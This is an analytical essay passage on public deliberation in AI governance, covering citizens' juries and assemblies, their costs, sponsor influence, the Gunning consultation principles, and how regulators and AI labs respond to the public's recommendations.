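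Henrietta Hopkins, whose company ran the deliberation, had feared that the speed would harm its quality. Afterwards she said she had kept to all the principles of deliberation and wanted to use "lightning deliberation" elsewhere. She was judging her own work, and the recommendations are uneven. One was that AI developers keep something like an aircraft's flight recorder, which would protect their intellectual property but let others see what happened when things went wrong. Another was for "inclusive collaboration" to set out a vision of life with AI, which would not commit a minister to any change. The panel's subject was very broad, so haste may not be the main reason for the vagueness.

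The pace was also hard on the members. One called the process exhausting and recalled people waking at 3am to write down questions for the next day. Meeting for four consecutive days in London may be convenient for organisers but difficult for working parents.

Connected by Data says that the panel came at "relatively little cost" and that such a review is a small percentage of a host event's total budget. Neither it nor the 2021 report's discussion of costs gives a sum, so a public body can't use them to decide whether it can afford a jury. Participants' time is easier to compare. The COVID-19 deliberation used about 250 hours (28 × 9), compared with more than 1,000 in Snohomish County. These figures leave out recruitment, facilitation, expert advice and report writing, which don't shrink in proportion to the hours of discussion.

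The final reply in the 2021 report is that doing without deliberation also has a cost. Even in an emergency, the authors argue, it may save effort overall if a use of data is likely to cause serious public concern. An invented example shows what would have to be true. If a jury costs £200,000 and public opposition would waste £10 million of work, the jury pays for itself by reducing the chance of that outcome by more than 2 percentage points:

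£200,000 ÷ £10,000,000 = 0.02

This seems a low bar for a large and controversial project, but the report has no measurements showing that juries meet it. One of its examples is the abandoned plan by Sidewalk Labs, a Google affiliate, to redevelop part of Toronto's waterfront. The company's proposed data trust failed to reassure the public, and Patel and her colleagues suggest that the city's development body could have asked residents what they expected before entering the partnership. They do not show that public opposition ended the project or that consulting residents would have saved it. The argument about backlash is plausible for large, contested projects but weak for small or routine ones.

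### A global assembly or many local ones

In March 2025, Patel and Rich Wilson of the Iswe Foundation argued that power over AI is global, so the public needs a Global Citizens' Assembly to influence it. The effects of AI do cross borders. A town can refuse to buy a chatbot for its schools, but it can't decide how a company on another continent trains the model.

AI affects people worldwide, but a few companies make many of the most important decisions about it, and the governments of the countries where they are based can regulate them directly. A national assembly in one of those countries might therefore have more influence over a developer than a global assembly would, but it would give no voice to people elsewhere who use the technology or are harmed by it. The strongest argument for a global assembly is fairness to those people.

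The Global Citizens' Assembly has since shown that such a meeting is feasible. Its *Global assemblies* reports that 105 people from more than 60 countries discussed how to feed everyone while tackling climate change, and produced 22 "Calls to Action". According to *Climate and food from a global perspective*, they met online for 14 three-hour sessions between 17 January and 14 March 2026, a total of 42 hours per member. Organisers paid them, grouped them by time zone and gave each member a local host who helped with translation and practical support.

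The Global Citizens' Assembly's *The Civic Assembly* explains how it chose its members. Local hosts recruited five to ten candidates at each of a set of points on a map. An algorithm then selected one person from each point so that the group resembled the world's population in gender, age, education and other traits. This is a clever way to reach people who would never see an invitation from an international organisation. It also gives the hosts some influence over the result, because the algorithm can choose only from the people they find.

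At this scale, each member stands for nearly 80 million people. If seats were allocated by population, India would have about 19 and the UK would probably have one, while most countries would have none. The organisers say their goal is meaningful discussion and that they achieve scale through links with thousands of local assemblies. One member, Anna Mbabazi, has continued the discussion in her village in Uganda.

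The Global Citizens' Assembly does not appear to have taken up AI yet. Its *Where everyone on Earth can take part* lists AI governance among the issues for which it is developing its model, but the work shown there concerns food and climate. Connected by Data says in its *Annual Report 2025–26* that it helped Iswe write a fundraising plan for a global assembly on AI. The Global Citizens' Assembly also co-organised a workshop in Geneva in July 2026 on bringing citizens into international AI governance (Davies 2026, *Citizens’ Track on AI Governance*).

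Before Patel and Wilson wrote, two supporters of citizens' assemblies had already objected to the idea of a global one. In *The Case for Local and Regional Public Engagement in Governing Artificial Intelligence*, Verhulst and Chwalisz (2025) argue that no global authority could enforce such an assembly's conclusions, and that global deliberations tend to produce recommendations too broad to implement. Their example is an earlier global assembly on climate, whose declaration consisted of seven high-level statements, each one sentence long. One asked governments to affirm and enforce the Paris Agreement. They found little concrete effect beyond the experience of the participants.

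Verhulst and Chwalisz would rather spend the money on local and regional assemblies, on assemblies linked to European Union law, and on training local people in AI and its governance. A hospital or university could ask such an assembly to help set its rules for AI. Verhulst and Chwalisz think that people trust a process more when they can see and influence its decisions, and that values differ from place to place. Tennison and Davies make a similar case using predictive policing. Residents might accept it if it sends patrols to streets with many burglaries, but reject it if it leads to more stop and search in neighbourhoods with large ethnic minority communities.

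Local deliberation can also reach far more people than a single assembly. In autumn 2025, over 1,000 students in 23 schools and other settings discussed generative AI in education, nearly ten times as many people as took part in the global assembly. They used a workshop kit that Connected by Data had designed for teachers. Connected by Data's annual report says the results shaped the Department for Education's safety standards for AI products. But the students were not a random sample, and many may have found it hard to speak freely in front of a teacher.

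The enforcement objection is strong against an assembly that claims to make decisions, but weaker against one that only tries to influence negotiations between governments. Patel does not seem to have published a reply to it. Wilson and three co-authors offer a partial answer in the July 2026 white paper on a citizens' track. According to a summary published by Connected by Data, they want international bodies to create "docking points" where officials would hear and consider evidence from deliberations around the world, and they ask funders to support both community and transnational assemblies.

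Verhulst and Chwalisz also favour a system with local and global layers, so the remaining disagreement is largely about which to fund first. The case for funding local assemblies first is stronger for now, because schools, hospitals and councils can act on their advice without waiting for a treaty. A national or EU assembly linked to a regulator is better suited to decisions about how companies train and release their most powerful models, since local bodies can't make those decisions and the UN can't impose them.

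## Whether sponsors control the process and whether decision-makers act on it

Even a jury that represents the population well can fail in two ways. Its sponsor, the body that commissions or pays for it, can steer it by choosing the question, the evidence or the people who run it. Or the jury can reach its conclusions freely, but nobody with power acts on them. The usual protections against these failures conflict to some extent. Keeping a sponsor at a distance makes a jury more independent, but a sponsor that took no part in the work may feel less bound by the result.

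### Asking the public too late

In the Ada Lovelace Institute's 2021 report, Patel and her colleagues warned that consultation can legitimise decisions already made. They added that participants may leave believing they had more power than they did, especially when there is no clear link between their comments and what designers do next.

Their example is Toronto's waterfront, where they thought the development body could have consulted residents before it entered a partnership with Sidewalk Labs. Instead, it assumed the partnership was acceptable and offered the public a role within it, through a civic data trust. The order matters because backing out of an agreement costs money and damages reputations. Officials who have signed one have a reason to listen only to the objections they can accommodate.

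English law has a test that covers this problem. The Gunning principles, which take their name from a court case against the London borough of Brent, require a public body that consults people to:

- consult while its proposals are still at a formative stage;
- give people enough information to consider the proposals intelligently;
- allow enough time for them to think and respond;
- take the responses conscientiously into account before it decides.

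Judges refer to these principles when someone challenges a public body's decision in court. Patel and her colleagues also treat them as a guide to how much influence a consultation is likely to have. The principles don't bind a private company that funds a citizens' jury, but they are useful for assessing the jury.

### DeepMind and the RSA jury

According to the RSA, DeepMind commissioned and paid for the 2018 jury on automated decisions but did not help devise or deliver it. The RSA designed the process, hired an independent lead facilitator and chose the topic with an advisory board it had selected. The nine advisers included employees of Accenture and Samsung, but nobody from DeepMind. The jury's question included the words "if any", so jurors could answer that no conditions would make automated decisions appropriate.

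| Gunning principle | What happened in the RSA jury | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Formative stage | Jurors considered automated decisions in general, not a proposal by DeepMind | Unclear: the company had no decision for them to influence |
| Enough information | An advisory board helped choose 24 expert witnesses, and jurors questioned them | Good |
| Enough time | Jurors met in May, June and October 2018 and received £355 each for attending every session | Good, though the RSA wondered whether the long gaps were wise |
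| Conscientious response | The RSA planned an event where organisations would respond to the jury; its note on the partnership records no promise by DeepMind to act | Weak |

The jury did well on information and time, which the RSA controlled, and less well where the outcome depended on DeepMind. The RSA refers readers to a DeepMind blog post for the company's account of its involvement. A commitment by DeepMind to answer the jury's recommendations would have been stronger if made before the jury met, because the company would not yet have known what they were.

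DeepMind kept its distance from the process, but the RSA was not wholly independent of DeepMind. In an earlier report on the project, the RSA called itself a partner of DeepMind's Ethics & Society programme and thanked the programme for its "generous support". A charity that hopes for more funding has a reason to avoid embarrassing its funder, even if the funder never asks for a favour. There is little sign that the RSA did so here, since the jury's conditions, including independent audits, could restrict companies like DeepMind.

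The RSA also controlled the written record. Its staff summarised each session and asked jurors to approve the summary at the start of the next one, but no later session followed the last one, so its summary could not be approved this way. The RSA suggests that future juries might keep their own records instead. That would be an easy safeguard to add, and it would help because whoever writes the report decides which remarks become findings.

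Patel's 2019 essay, which presented this jury as a model, does not discuss DeepMind's role as sponsor. The RSA's acknowledgments for the jury don't name her.

### Limits on what a jury may ask

Even a sponsor that is not a company and does not want a particular answer can restrict a jury. Pop Stefanija and Heyman (2026), in *Deliberating the algorithmic future*, examine a jury they helped organise in Brussels on an imagined AI system that would decide which households received electricity during a shortage. The jury was part of a research project on AI, so the researchers told the facilitators to discourage members from asking whether anyone should use AI for this purpose at all.

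One juror wrote in a questionnaire, "Your process has a lot of bias on a lot of different levels," and identified the main one as the absence of debate about whether AI was necessary or desirable.

Other choices narrowed the discussion further. The expert witnesses were a computer scientist and a legal scholar. Practical constraints and the researchers' own assumptions about expertise kept out members of local energy-sharing schemes, who might have proposed a solution that didn't involve AI. The system existed only as an idea, so nobody could tell jurors what data it would use or how it would make decisions. The jury produced seven guiding principles, including fairness, privacy and transparency. Pop Stefanija and Heyman admit that these resemble the abstract lists that expert committees write, which they had hoped a jury would improve on.

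The jury was also small by the end. The organisers selected 20 of 100 volunteers, but only 14 came to the first eight-hour session, 12 to the second and nine to the last. With so few people and no second jury given an open question, the study can't show that members would have rejected the system if the organisers had let them. It does show that professional facilitators are not a sufficient safeguard, because here they carried out the restriction.

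A narrow question is sometimes justified. A jury that can discuss everything may give advice too vague to use, and a council that has openly debated whether to buy a system may reasonably ask a jury only how to run it. But nobody in Brussels had held that debate first. One safeguard is to let members write the question. The Citizens' Biometrics Council did this, according to the Ada Lovelace Institute's *Listening to the public* (2023), and its members chose to ask what "is or isn't ok" about the use of biometrics. That wording allowed them to object to a use altogether.

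### Opposition from outside the process

Cohen and Suzor (2024), in *Contesting the public interest in AI governance*, doubt that better-designed juries alone would solve this problem inside companies. A company that seeks public input usually decides which questions are open and which recommendations are feasible. It can leave out whatever most threatens its business, sometimes without meaning to. If the exercise aims at consensus, the agreement may hide that some people lost the argument or never took part.

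Cohen and Suzor's remedy is to make it easier for outsiders to challenge a company's decisions. They argue that people need to be able to organise around a shared complaint, and that critics need information the company doesn't control, for example from independent audits. They also want to divide power, so that those who run the company do not also have the last word on whether it serves the public. They want these things in addition to deliberation.

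Patel had made part of this argument in a 2019 essay, in which she supported the Google employees' campaign against a Pentagon contract. That campaign is a good example of what Cohen and Suzor have in mind, because management did not choose its subject. Patel also called for trustworthy governance that society helps to shape, but she did not say who should choose a jury's question or what should happen if a sponsor dislikes the answer. The Gunning principles in the 2021 report come closer to a procedure for keeping a sponsor from controlling a jury, though they make the sponsor itself responsible for consulting fairly.

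Outside pressure favours people who are already organised or hard to replace. Google's engineers have far more influence over Google than someone denied a benefit by an algorithm does. A jury can help people in that position by showing that members of the public with no part in a campaign agreed with them after hearing both sides. For this to work, the organisers need the right to publish the full recommendations, including any dissent, even if the sponsor dislikes them.

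### From recommendation to outcome

The clearest example of politicians following a panel's advice comes from Denmark. The Danish Board of Technology ran consensus conferences from 1986 to 2011. At each one, experts briefed a group of citizens, who then wrote a report on where they agreed and disagreed about a technology. The board sent these reports to parliament and the press.

Parliament endorsed the panels' advice against funding food irradiation and genetic modification. This is good evidence that the advice reached people who could act on it, but not that it changed their minds, since members of parliament may already have opposed the spending. Settling this would require knowing how they intended to vote before they read the reports, which the Ada Lovelace Institute's case study does not cover.

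The Citizens' Biometrics Council had a second chance to influence policy in November 2022, when the ICO, the Ada Lovelace Institute and the engagement company Hopkins Van Mil brought back 30 of its 50 members to discuss the ICO's plans for guidance on biometric data. The members met online three times, for just over five hours in total, and received £130 each. ICO staff presented their proposals and answered questions.

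The timing was good by the standard of the Gunning principles, because the ICO held the workshops about nine months before it published its draft guidance in August 2023. Members thought the ICO had taken strong steps towards meeting their earlier recommendations. But they questioned whether it had the powers and staff to stop every unlawful or unacceptable use of biometrics, and many still wanted new legislation. One said they felt positive about the ICO's response to the recommendations but "still somewhat apprehensive" about how organisations would use biometric data.

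The ICO said that the Council had helped it "in framing what the law expects organisations to do". That is more acknowledgement than most juries receive, but it is general. A stronger response would list the Council's 30 recommendations and state what the ICO did about each. The statement accompanied a draft that was open for comment until October 2023, so it shows that members influenced the regulator's thinking at that stage, but not which of their views reached the rules that organisations must follow.

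The members wanted new legislation, but the ICO can't pass laws. It can only interpret existing ones and press the government to change them. If parliament did pass a biometrics law, the Council would be only one possible cause, because an independent legal review by the barrister Matthew Ryder, which the institute had commissioned, also found that the existing legal framework was "not fit for purpose".

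The ICO was much closer to this process than DeepMind was to the RSA jury. It helped write the research questions and contributed to the institute's report on the workshops. This probably made the discussion more useful to ICO staff, but it also meant that the ICO helped decide what members would be asked about its own plans. Members still criticised the ICO's powers, which suggests that it did not control the result.

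It is simpler to judge whether Snohomish County acts on its assembly's recommendations, because the assembly considered the county's own use of AI, which the county can change without waiting for a company or a national parliament. New America announced that two county officials, Jared Mead and Nate Nehring, would discuss the assembly with members and organisers at an online event on 2 November 2026. Their attendance would show interest but would not commit the county to anything. A more useful measure is how many of the assembly's 35 recommendations the county adopts, and whether it gives reasons for rejecting the rest.

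### What AI companies do with public input

Companies have fewer duties to listen than public bodies do. For *Going public* (2023), Groves, Peppin and colleagues interviewed nine people who worked in commercial AI labs and three outside experts between September 2022 and January 2023. Patel was not an author, but the researchers were her colleagues or successors at the Ada Lovelace Institute. They found that labs took a piecemeal approach to participation, which gave participants no decision-making power and had little lasting effect on the labs.

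Most interviewees favoured public participation but said that it was expensive, that no team was clearly responsible for it, and that employers did not reward people who did it. Companies also had little reason to publish what they learned, partly because they saw their methods as intellectual property. General-purpose AI made the task harder, since it is difficult to ask people about the effects of a system that might be used for almost anything.

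One interviewee at a large company recalled being told to "go back and get a different answer" from participants. This is a plain case of a sponsor trying to control the result, but the account is one anonymous employee's recollection, and the study is too small to show how often this happens.

The same interviewee said that five years of critical headlines about technology companies had not affected share price or revenue. If the loss of legitimacy that Patel describes doesn't cost a company money, the company has little commercial reason to fund a jury, let alone obey one. Most interviewees saw a role for regulation in encouraging participation, and two pointed to the American approval process for medical devices, which requires companies to involve patients.

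Labs have since run larger and more public exercises. Cohen and Suzor list pilot citizens' assemblies by Meta, an OpenAI programme that funded research on democratic ways to govern AI, and an Anthropic project that asked 1,000 Americans to propose and vote on rules for its chatbot Claude. Meta also worked with Stanford on the four-country forum about chatbots. These exercises show that cost and scale no longer prevent labs from asking the public, but they do less to address the complaint about power, because the companies can still choose the questions and decide what to do with the answers.

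A lab could change this without handing over its decisions. Before an exercise began, the lab could name the product or policy that the results might affect, set a date for its reply and agree to let an outside body publish the recommendations. It would then lose some credibility if it ignored them. The Gunning principles already set roughly these terms for public bodies, and a company could accept them too.

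### Making deliberation permanent

One-off juries depend on a sponsor who is willing to listen. Institutionalisation would reduce that dependence by making deliberation a regular part of decision-making. The Ada Lovelace Institute's 2021 report uses two definitions of institutionalisation from the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD). In one, a law requires deliberation so that it continues when governments change. In the other, public bodies repeat it because people have come to expect it. Patel's 2019 call for a standing "public deliberation infrastructure" is compatible with either.

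In 2021, Patel and her colleagues knew of no successful pilot for data-sharing partnerships. They took from the charity Involve three points at which organisers might build deliberation into one. Members of the public could help set the partnership's purpose before it exists, help write its rules and decide who benefits, or check later whether it kept its promises. The first would have suited Toronto. The last might give the public the most influence, because a panel that returns after a year can ask what the sponsor did with its advice.

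The Danish board was created by law, and its annual report to a parliamentary committee kept citizens' panels in contact with politicians for 25 years. But a parliament that creates such a body can also abolish it, as Denmark's did. A more modest law, requiring any public body that commissions a jury to answer each recommendation in public by a fixed date, might last longer because it would cost less. Elected politicians would still make the final decision but would have to explain it.

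The Citizens' Track, the July 2026 proposal for "docking points" in international AI governance, aims to institutionalise deliberation across borders. Davies, Field Reid, Oman and Wilson published their white paper to coincide with the opening of the United Nations' first Global Dialogue on AI Governance, and they see the 2027 AI summit in Geneva as the next opportunity.

Patel is not an author of the paper, and her links to the campaign are indirect. She has written with Wilson, and the Global Citizens' Assembly, which she has directed, is among the supporters listed on the campaign's website. The campaign also builds on Public Voices in AI, a project she worked on, according to the University of Sheffield's *Amplifying public voice at the UN AI for Good summit*. She therefore probably sympathises with the proposal, but its details are the work of its four authors.

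The evidence behind the campaign is mainly about participation. The University of Sheffield reports that an accompanying case book covers more than 80 public processes on AI from the past five years, with over 200,000 participants from more than 95 countries. That averages about 2,500 people per process, so some must have been far larger than a jury. These totals show that people will take part when asked, but not how often a government or company changed a decision as a result.

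The docking points are meant to supply that influence, but they ask for only a weak commitment from leaders, who would provide space to "hear, consider and engage with" what the public had said. This resembles the Gunning duty to take responses conscientiously into account. However, a British public body that neglects that duty can be taken to court, while a government that ignored a docking point would face only criticism. In September 2026 the campaign held workshops to design a toolkit for community assemblies. The toolkit will help people run more of them, but diplomats and ministers would still have to agree to respond.
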